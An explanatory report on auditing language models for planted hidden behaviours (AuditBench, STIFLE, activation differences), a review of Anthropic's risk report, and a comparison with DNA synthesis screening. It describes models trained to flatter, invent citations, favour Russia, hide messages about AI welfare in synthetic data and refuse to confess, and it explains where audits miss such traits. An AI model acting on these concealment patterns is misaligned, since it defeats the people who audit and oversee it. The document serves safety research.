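Dishonesty is an obvious thing to test for, but to find a behaviour that nobody has thought of, a developer needs an open-ended audit, in which a person or another model questions the student and follows up anything odd. Developers can also audit a teacher this way before it writes any data. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how often audits succeed by running them on models with a deliberately planted hidden behaviour.

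The researchers started from Llama 3.3 70B and chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety and quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 documents that described it. They then trained each model not to admit to its behaviour, using one of two methods, for a total of 56 models.

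The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could write system prompts and hold conversations with the model under investigation, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. After generating 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if a judge decided that any of the ten was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

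| Auditor's tools | Successful audits |
|---|---:|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation and reports from Petri, an automated audit program | 30.9% |
| Conversation and many replies with prewritten openings | 51.6% |
| Conversation and many user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Conversation and many continuations of plain text | 58.0% |

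The three most successful tools all make the model write something other than an ordinary reply. For each tool, a separate model generated a wide range of prompts for the auditor. When the auditor had to write the prompts itself, the three tools did no better than conversation alone.

Some tools hindered the auditor. For example, a model steered towards honesty often confessed to misbehaviour it did not have, which led the auditor to pursue false leads. Auditors also misread evidence. Petri's reports clearly described how one model's enthusiasm grew over a conversation, but the auditor mistook this for flattery and missed the behaviour.

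How a model had learned its behaviour greatly affected the audits' success. Averaged over all the tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, and 22.2% of the time on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. On the second group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A student that imitates a teacher's answers also learns from examples rather than descriptions, so the lower figure may be more relevant, although students in subliminal learning experiments are not trained to conceal anything.

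The auditor easily found behaviours that appear in most conversations. Using conversation alone, it identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits. But it rarely identified a model that gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and behaved normally with everyone else.

Having the model write user messages often solved that problem. The model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which revealed the context the auditor needed to test. With this technique, the auditor succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 audits of the model trained on conversations, when both had the weaker training against confessing. The technique can reveal a context that nobody thought to try, but probably only if that context appeared in the training data. A student trained on number sequences would have seen only users who asked for numbers.

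In another planted behaviour, the model inserts messages about AI welfare into its output, but only when it classifies its task as generating synthetic data. An auditor who just chatted with such a teacher would be unlikely to see these messages.

Suppose 10% of students have a hidden behaviour and an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 58% of the hidden behaviours, a clean result lowers the chance that a student has one from 10% to about 4.5%. If it finds 22%, the chance falls only to about 8%.

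Real audits could do better or worse. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, is well behind current models, and a stronger one would probably find more. But Haiku knew that each model had a planted behaviour and could make ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones. Because every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, the benchmark also does not measure how often an audit would falsely flag a harmless model.

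### Anthropic's case and METR's doubts

Developers already rely partly on such tests to judge whether their models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats pervasive misalignment separately from misalignment that depends on context. Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe pervasive misalignment that it does not know about. It bases this on its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to be adversarial, on how it trained the current models, and on its alignment assessment.

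Anthropic makes the weaker claim that the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment is low. It lists as a limitation that this kind of misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026, but they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples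 that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. The reviewers question the strength of the evidence but do not claim to have found misalignment. Still, if the risk is low mostly because the models are not yet capable of great harm, the same tests will offer less reassurance about more capable models.

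### Finding an unknown trait in the weights

A developer with access to the student's weights can look for a trait without guessing which questions would bring it out. Egan and colleagues' method, STIFLE, relies on the idea that a teacher leaves the same trait in all the data it generates, while the skills a student learns vary by dataset. The developer has one teacher generate several datasets on different tasks, then trains a fresh copy of the same base model on each. The developer then subtracts the base model's weights from each student's to get one weight change per dataset.

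The next step is to look for a direction in which all the students moved by nearly the same amount. A direction here is a particular combination of changes to the weights, and a student's loading on it measures how far training moved the student that way. Suppose that four students have these loadings on a trait direction and a capability direction:

| Direction | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 | Student 4 | Mean | Variance | Mean ÷ variance |
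|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Trait | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Capability | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The average weight change is five times larger in the capability direction than in the trait direction. Dividing the mean in each direction by its variance makes the trait component 100 times larger than the capability component. If the two directions are at right angles, this raises the trait's share of the squared length from about 4% to 99.99%.

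A developer does not know the trait and capability directions in advance, so Egan and colleagues do the division for all directions at once. They average the weight changes to get Δ̄ and compute a matrix S that records how the changes vary and covary across datasets. Their estimate of the trait direction is

û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

where the denominator only scales the result to length 1. S has a row and a column for every weight, which would make it impossibly large, but everything the calculation needs lies in the space spanned by the few weight changes. With nine students, it comes down to solving a nine-by-nine system of equations.

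Egan and colleagues prove that û lies close to the trait direction under three assumptions:

- Every dataset moves the student the same way along the trait direction, and much more consistently than along any capability direction.
- Datasets that teach more of a capability do not systematically teach more or less of the trait.
- The datasets vary enough for the changes specific to each task to cancel out in the average.

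In the proof, inconsistency is the variance divided by the squared mean. In the example, it is 0.01 for the trait and 0.2 for the capability. The share of û that points away from the trait is therefore at most (0.01/0.2)², or 0.25%, apart from a small error that depends on how closely the assumptions hold. The proof also requires at least two more datasets than shared capabilities, so nine datasets allow for at most seven capabilities.

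### What the weight method found

The researchers tested STIFLE on animal preferences, using data from ten tasks, including writing code. To test it on one task, they estimated the trait direction from the nine students trained on the others. They then removed part of the tenth student's weight change along that direction. In every case they report, some amount of removal eliminated the preference while the student kept its performance on the task. They did not measure task performance for code.

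This shows that the direction contains the trait, but not that a developer could identify it. To test that, Egan and colleagues changed the weights much further along the same line. On a scale where removing the whole component is a change of 1, the preference came back somewhere above 1, and task performance dropped sharply. Between about 5 and 8, the student mentioned the animal even when asked about its least favourite animal or unrelated matters such as the capital of France. Beyond that, it wrote nonsense.

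A developer could therefore identify the trait by reading the student's answers to ordinary questions, without a list of suspected traits. It is not obvious why this works, because the animal reappears even though a change greater than 1 pushes the student away from the trait direction.

STIFLE always returns some direction, but Egan and colleagues note that it "does not certify that this direction is a trait or disposition". The most consistent thing the students learned could be a harmless habit, such as keeping answers short. They describe STIFLE as a screening procedure whose output a person has to interpret. If pushing the weights far along the direction changes nothing, they conclude that no trait satisfying their assumptions passed to the students. A trait that violates those assumptions could still have passed.

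They argue that such traits are less dangerous. A trait that passes through only some datasets is unlikely to appear reliably in the student, and a preference or a tendency to flatter is rarely necessary for the skills that distillation teaches. This seems reasonable for animal preferences, but less so for the business training in Opus 4.7. A dishonest negotiator may get better deals, and the model's business results worsened when Anthropic dropped the training. If dishonesty helps with the task, datasets that teach more of the skill may also teach more dishonesty, contrary to the second assumption.

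An erratic trait, such as a backdoor with a rare trigger, could also do a great deal of harm, but Egan and colleagues leave such traits to future work. Their experiments also made consistent traits likely, because the teacher had the same system prompt on every task. All the experiments used Qwen2.5-7B with rank-8 LoRA, so it is not yet known whether the method works with full fine-tuning or in a larger model.

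The method also needs several varied datasets from one teacher. A developer who buys a single finished dataset does not have them, and a developer who trains on a mixture from many teachers would first have to separate the data by source.

### Traces in the student's activations

A developer can also run the student and its base model on the same texts and subtract the base model's activations from the student's at each layer. The average difference over many texts shows what the training added regardless of a text's subject. To interpret this average, the developer can calculate which words it would make more likely, or add a scaled-up copy of it to the base model's activations and read the output.

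Minder and colleagues found in 2025 that narrow fine-tuning, training on a single subject or behaviour, leaves traces that are easy to read in this way. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, a language model that examined such differences could infer the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than models that could only ask questions. Hadley and Gultepe report that Minder and colleagues have since also found readable traces of subliminal learning.

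The traces may depend on how the teacher acquired its trait. Hadley and Gultepe ran students and their base models on ordinary number sequences and translated the average difference between them into words. For students of teachers with a steering vector, the top words were forms of the animal's name, such as "Cats" and "Eagles". For students of prompted teachers, the words included "loneliness", "infants" and "Question", although these students had also picked up the preference. Searching the differences for the animal's name would therefore have identified only the first group.

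*AuditBench* offers some evidence on whether access to a model's internals helps an auditor, though none of its tools compared a model with its base model. Tools that read or changed the activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same training against confessing, and they lowered the rate by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training.

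These averages include some successes. One model gave sceptical answers about AI regulation, but only in discussions of specific legislation. The auditor identified this in 1 of 16 audits by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed active features related to regulation and criticism of government. The auditor then asked about AI policy until the bias became clear. However, several techniques that needed no access to the activations did better, succeeding in 15 of 16 audits.

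Sheshadri and colleagues caution that narrow fine-tuning may make their models easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour emerges more diffusely. A production student learns from many datasets over several stages of training, and its difference from the base model reflects all of them. A trait from one teacher would be a small part of that difference, and nobody has shown that an auditor could pick it out.

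## How DNA synthesis companies screen for sequences of concern

Companies that make DNA to order also have to judge a string of symbols by what it might do later. A customer sends a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T, which stand for the four nucleotides, or building blocks, of DNA, and the company makes the molecule and ships it. To keep dangerous material from people who might misuse it, many companies check orders for sequences of concern, which are DNA or RNA sequences that a company should review because they may contribute to harm.

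DNA synthesis screening is much older than the screening of synthetic training data. An American company began testing screening software after the attacks of 2001, years before any government guidance existed (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) calls synthesis the key chokepoint for preventing misuse, because it is where a digital design becomes physical material.

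### From order to shipment

Screening starts with a program that compares the ordered sequence with databases of known sequences. One simple measure of similarity is percent identity, the share of positions at which two aligned sequences have the same letter. If two stretches of 200 letters differ at 10 positions, they are 95% identical. Under 2010 guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), a company looks for the closest match in a public database. It follows up if that match comes from a legally controlled organism or toxin and no sequence from an uncontrolled source matches equally well.

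The program compares proteins as well as DNA. A cell reads a gene three letters at a time, and each triplet stands for one amino acid in the protein. Reading can start at any of three positions on either strand, so the program translates the ordered sequence in six ways and compares each result with known proteins.

Checking only the closest match is easy to automate, but it misses a worrying match in second place. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* contrasts this rule with the practice of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group whose members had a person review every match. HHS knew of the criticism but thought it would be hard to write clear criteria for when an order needs a human reviewer.

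Under the IGSC's protocol, an expert who reviews a match can accept the order, accept it subject to further checks on the customer, or reject it. In 2009, two of the largest manufacturers proposed replacing the expert with an automatic check against a prepared list of sequences of concern. According to Epstein and colleagues, this would have been faster and cheaper but less comprehensive, and after criticism the companies withdrew the proposal within months.

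Developers of newer software are again trying to automate screening fully. SecureDNA, a free system that began at the MIT Media Lab in 2019, compares orders with its database while both are encrypted. This keeps customers' designs confidential and prevents anyone from reading the database as a guide to dangerous sequences.

The company also checks who is buying. IGSC members ask for the customer's institution, address and contact details and compare names with government lists. If the order contains a sequence from a regulated organism, they verify the customer independently and ask what the sequence is for. HHS's guidance lists warning signs such as an unclear identity, a proposed use that does not fit the customer's job, or an unusual method of payment. *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, a web page from ASPR, the HHS office responsible for the guidance, adds that everyone who passes on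 a sequence of concern should record the transfer.

These checks matter because a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order the same sequence that an attacker would want. The company uses the match to see what the sequence resembles, and the customer check to help judge whether this buyer should have it. Serious cases seem to be rare. In *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, a 2025 public-radio story from WBHM, the head of policy and biosecurity at Twist Bioscience, a major supplier, says the company referred orders to law enforcement fewer than five times in ten years. The true number of serious cases may be higher, because the company can refer only what it notices.

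### Lists of organisms or harmful functions

The simplest definition of a sequence of concern is a sequence from an organism or toxin on an official list. HHS used this definition in 2010, relying on the lists that already governed the possession and export of dangerous organisms and toxins, so companies did not have to decide for themselves what was dangerous. It would also have been odd to restrict the DNA of an organism that anyone could legally buy.

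There was also a scientific reason to use a list. The US National Academies concluded the same year that nobody could yet predict from a genetic sequence whether an organism would cause disease. A list at least gives every company the same starting point, and a company can apply it without knowing what each gene does.

A list of organisms is a rough guide to which sequences could cause harm. Every living thing needs genes for basic work such as copying DNA and using energy, and a dangerous bacterium's versions may be nearly the same as those of its harmless relatives. *Annotation of Functions of Sequences of Concern* explains that pathogens have specific molecules that let them exploit a host, which related harmless microbes, sometimes of the same species, lack. A rule that covers a listed organism's whole genome will therefore flag many genes that have nothing to do with disease.

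A definition based on similarity can also cover useful organisms. A US law of 2004 made it a crime to synthesise one dangerous virus, or any virus with at least 85% of its gene sequence, without permission. This arguably covered the virus used in the vaccine against it. DNA manufacturers worried that an ordinary order could make them party to a serious crime, and a government advisory board recommended repealing the law.

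To avoid flagging harmless shared genes, the 2023 HHS guidance and the UK's guidance both exempt any sequence that also occurs in an unregulated organism. But *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (2025), a comparison of screening tools on test sequences from the US standards agency, cautions that a gene's presence in an unregulated organism does not make it benign. This exemption can therefore let through some genes that contribute to disease.

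Defining concern by function would deal with both problems. A company would review any gene that helps cause disease, whatever organism it came from, and ignore a listed organism's genes for routine cell functions. Mehta and Hopkins add that AI tools can generate sequences that appear on no list, so they expect standards based on what a screening tool can detect to last longer than fixed reference databases.

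It is difficult to determine what a sequence does. *ADAPT* (2026), a proposal for a research programme on AI-enabled biological threats, notes that current annotations cover only a fraction of the known functions that help pathogens cause disease. Programs that predict a protein's function perform substantially worse on rare functions, including harmful ones, than on common ones. Existing labels can also mislead. Researchers have called ordinary metabolic and structural genes "virulence factors" because a pathogen needs them to survive in its host.

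A broad functional definition also leaves companies with hard decisions about which sequences are of concern. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* (2026) finds that vague wording about what "contributes" to disease leads companies to judge the same sequence differently. Companies risk breaking the rules if they are too lax and losing customers if they are too strict. A detailed public database would help them decide, but several commenters on the draft 2023 guidance warned that it could also help someone looking for dangerous sequences.

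US policy has varied on which sequences companies should screen for. The 2023 guidance recommended that companies extend screening to harmful sequences from unregulated organisms as soon as practical. A draft framework in April 2024 covered every sequence unique to a regulated organism or toxin. The final version that September covered only genes from regulated sources that were known to contribute to disease or toxicity, with plans to add genes from other sources in 2026. According to a Johns Hopkins University guide for companies (Center for Health Security, 2025), the framework also let them exempt sequences with no known risk.

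The two approaches may be closer in practice than the argument suggests. *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* (2026) describes a collection of 1.1 million test sequences from controlled organisms and toxins, their uncontrolled relatives, common laboratory organisms and artificial constructs. Four screening systems already classified more than 80% of them the same way. Experts and other interested parties then worked out rules for the rest, including rules for recognising important classes of low-risk genes.

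All four systems could miss the same sequence, so their agreement doesn't prove that they are right. They also disagreed on up to a fifth of the 1.1 million sequences. That is a lot, but the collection deliberately includes close relatives of dangerous organisms, which are probably harder to classify than most customers' orders.

### What false alarms cost

Every match that needs an expert costs money, even when the order is harmless. Suppose a company receives a million orders a year and its program flags 1% of the harmless ones. Experts then have about 10,000 orders to review, which takes 2,500 hours at 15 minutes each. If only one of the million orders is meant to cause harm, experts spend nearly all of that time on legitimate orders.

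In comments to HHS in 2020, companies and others reported that screening made up a rising share of the cost of short DNA strands, because the price of synthesis had fallen but experts' salaries had not. They also reported a shortage of qualified reviewers.

Screening shorter sequences adds to the problem because a short stretch can resemble part of something dangerous without being closely related to it. In the comparison using NIST's test set, one tool flagged a fragment of a virus that infects bacteria because a stretch of 63 DNA letters, once translated, matched part of a protein from a listed virus. The other tools did not flag the fragment, and NIST did not label it a sequence of concern.

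A developer who sets a text classifier's threshold faces a similar choice between missing harmful documents and wasting effort on harmless ones. But the developer can usually delete a harmless document with little loss, because a training set contains many others. A DNA company that refuses a harmless order may delay somebody's research and lose a customer, so it has a stronger reason to review an order again before refusing it.

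### AI-written variants of hazardous proteins

Similarity search works best when a dangerous sequence resembles one that somebody has already catalogued. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested what happens when it doesn't. They used openly available AI software to write versions of hazardous proteins that were meant to look different but still work the same way. Microsoft, where the project began, compares this to paraphrasing a text.

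The researchers generated DNA codes for more than 75,000 variants and ran them through the kind of screening software that synthesis companies use. The tools could not detect the variants reliably. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a longer account of the project by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, specifies that only some of the tools had this weakness.

The team included people from DNA companies and organisations that make screening software, so it could develop and deploy patches during the project. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft scientist who helped lead the work, writes in *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary on his website, that the researchers worked with four commercial synthesis companies. The patched tools detected an average of 97% of the variants that computer measures had rated more likely to keep the original protein's function.

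The 97% figure covers only the variants that the computer rated more likely to work, and it is an average over several tools, so an individual tool may do worse. It also describes one collection of variants, made with the design software of the time. Epstein and colleagues' summary of the result, that the patch flagged all but 3% of malicious orders, is therefore too broad. A follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026), found that two of four patched tools passed a further test unchanged and that the other two improved after upgrades.

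Nobody made the proteins to see whether they worked. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins, told the radio reporter that laboratory tests would be an important reality check, but that treaties against developing biological weapons might rule them out. The experiment therefore measures how well screening software detects variants that computer predictions rate as dangerous. If many of these variants would not have worked, the original weakness was less serious than it looks. The 97% figure also leaves out any working variants that the predictions missed.

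In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University points out that even with a correct prediction, an attacker would need expertise, equipment, time and money to produce enough of a working toxin. He still considers the risk serious because screening relies heavily on similarity to known sequences, and design tools can produce proteins with little such similarity.

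The researchers and the journal withheld some of the data and software. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit that also offers free screening software, decides who has a legitimate need for them. Horvitz says this is the first time a scientific publication has managed hazardous information this way. The arrangement lets qualified researchers check the result without publishing a collection of sequences that screening tools once missed.

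### The rules in December 2026

No rule yet requires every company that sells synthetic DNA in the US, the EU or the UK to screen its orders, but other laws apply to some sequences. In the US, for example, a company can be liable for supplying certain regulated sequences to someone who lacks permission to have them, which gives it a reason to screen.

| Place | Measure | Status | Who has to comply |
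|---|---|---|---|
| US | National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening | Issued on 5 November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them |
| EU | Biotech Act | Proposed in December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 | Nobody yet, but it would cover all businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU |
| UK | Screening guidance for users and providers | Published in October 2024 | Nobody, as the guidance is voluntary |

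The new US policy replaces the 2024 framework, which relied on companies to attest to their own compliance. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026), a guide from a compliance-training company, explains that NIST will now set standards and verify the organisations that carry out the screening. HHS, working with the Department of Agriculture, will keep a public list of approved suppliers. Once the purchasing rules take effect, researchers with federal life-science funding must buy from suppliers on that list.

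An approved supplier will have to send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a verified screener, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's laboratory. These machines will have to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

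*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes verification and penalties as the policy's main strengths. NIST will maintain the definition of sequences of concern and test screeners and suppliers by simulating attempts at misuse. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

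The main gap is that companies, private laboratories and individuals spending private money can still buy from suppliers that do not screen. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives an estimate that about 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Suppliers that serve both markets may choose to screen everyone, but the policy does not require it. A future administration could also change the policy, and NIST's work depends on its funding. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, could extend screening to the private market, and major American synthesis companies support legislation of this kind.

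The EU's proposal would apply more broadly than the American policy because it does not depend on who funds the buyer. Mehta and Hopkins report that member states would audit suppliers according to risk and could fine them up to 5% of their annual global revenue. The proposal is not binding until the EU adopts the Act.

Under the UK's guidance, companies should verify every customer's identity, have customers update their details every 18 months, and keep records of orders containing sequences of concern for at least three years. The guidance has no enforcement mechanism comparable to the American funding rule.

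Screening coverage appears patchy. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites data on more than 700 known suppliers worldwide. Outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of them, though some of the others may screen without advertising it. China has no national screening guidance, but large Chinese suppliers belong to the IGSC and declare that they follow its protocol.

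Even if a company is known to screen, its screening may not work. In *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, Beal and Alexanian (2025) wrote that there was no agreed way to verify that a company's screening works, which left responsible companies with extra costs and customers with claims that nobody could check. NIST's new role is meant to change that in the US.

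*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out goals for 2030 for Sentinel Bio, which funds work in this area. The goals are for more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% of suppliers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. Reaching them would make misuse harder, but some suppliers would still not screen and some would fail the tests.

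### Similarity search and content filters

Screening DNA against a database of dangerous sequences works much like filtering text with a keyword list or embeddings. All three methods compare new material with examples that people have already judged harmful, so they work best on threats that resemble known ones. They also flag harmless material, as when a keyword list rejects articles about vaccines or a DNA screen flags ordinary genes.

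Researchers in both fields have also tested rewritten material. Wittmann and colleagues rewrote hazardous proteins, Gisler and colleagues had an animal-loving model paraphrase ordinary sentences, and the checks missed something in both cases. But a rewritten toxin that still works is as harmful as the original, so the hazard is in the sequence being screened. Better software can look for it, and patches to the screening software caught most of the variants rated likely to work.

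A stricter check of meaning would probably have found nothing more in the paraphrased sentences. So the success of the patches to DNA screening is a reason to improve filters for harmful content, but little reason to expect that similar improvements would catch a signal that isn't in the text's meaning.

DNA screening is a better model for how to measure misses. Wittmann and colleagues knew which hazardous protein each variant came from, so they could count how many variants the tools failed to flag. NIST plans to keep testing verified screeners. Regulators could reasonably ask large AI developers to publish a miss rate too. That rate would cover only the kinds of harm in the test set, as it does for DNA.

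### Function prediction and effect prediction

Predicting what a protein does from its sequence is similar to predicting how a dataset will affect a student model. Both are attempts to judge something by its effects instead of its resemblance to known threats, and both miss some of the most important cases.

A toxin that damages human cells does so regardless of which company made it or who ordered it. Once researchers have established that a toxin is harmful, every screener can add its sequence to a database and use the entry for years. But the effect of the owl numbers depends on the base model and the training procedure, so a shared list of harmful datasets would also have to name both for each entry.

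A protein's effect also depends partly on context. A gene may do nothing in one organism and contribute to disease in another, and the 2023 HHS guidance refers to harm from sequences placed in "new genetic frameworks". The effect can also depend on the dose and on who is exposed. But these biological facts are the same whichever company screens the order, while a dataset's effect can change every time a developer releases a new base model.

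Combinations are a problem for screening both DNA orders and training data. HHS advises companies to consider a customer's orders together as well as individually, because the pieces could form a sequence that a program would detect if it checked them as a whole. A mixture of datasets, however, can bring out misalignment in a student model without containing anything a reader would recognise as harmful.

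A developer has the advantage of knowing which student model it will train, while a DNA synthesis company knows only what the customer says about how the DNA will be used.

### Customer checks and provenance

Customer checks and provenance records both add information that the material itself does not contain. DNA synthesis companies use customer checks to learn where a sequence is going, whereas developers use provenance records to learn where their data came from.

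Misuse of DNA usually requires a person who intends it, so the buyer's identity and purpose are informative. A dataset, however, can pass on a trait even when everyone involved is honest. Checking that a data supplier is reputable would help against deliberate poisoning, but not against a preference the supplier doesn't know its model has.

In biology, the closest equivalent to provenance is a mark on the sequence itself. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* (2026) describes SynthID Bio, a proof of concept from Google DeepMind for watermarking AI-designed proteins without degrading their function. A DNA synthesis company could use such a mark to identify sequences from a particular design tool. As with text, a missing watermark wouldn't show where a sequence came from. The mark also wouldn't show whether the protein was safe.

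### Testing a student and making a protein

The analogy is weakest at the last stage. Behavioural tests have limits, but a developer who doubts a dataset can still train a student model on it, test the model and delete the model if something is wrong.

Nobody can test a suspected toxin so casually, because making it would create what screening exists to prevent. Researchers have to rely on knowledge of natural proteins and on computer predictions, which is why the 97% refers to variants that were only predicted to work. The check before synthesis is also the last point at which a DNA company fully controls the material.

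DNA synthesis companies screen sequences before making them because testing them directly would be dangerous. Screening works reasonably well because whether a protein is harmful does not depend on who examines its sequence. For AI developers, what counts as harmful is less stable, but they can usually test data directly by training a model on it and checking the model's behavior. Biosecurity's reliance on screening therefore does not justify relying on it for training data.
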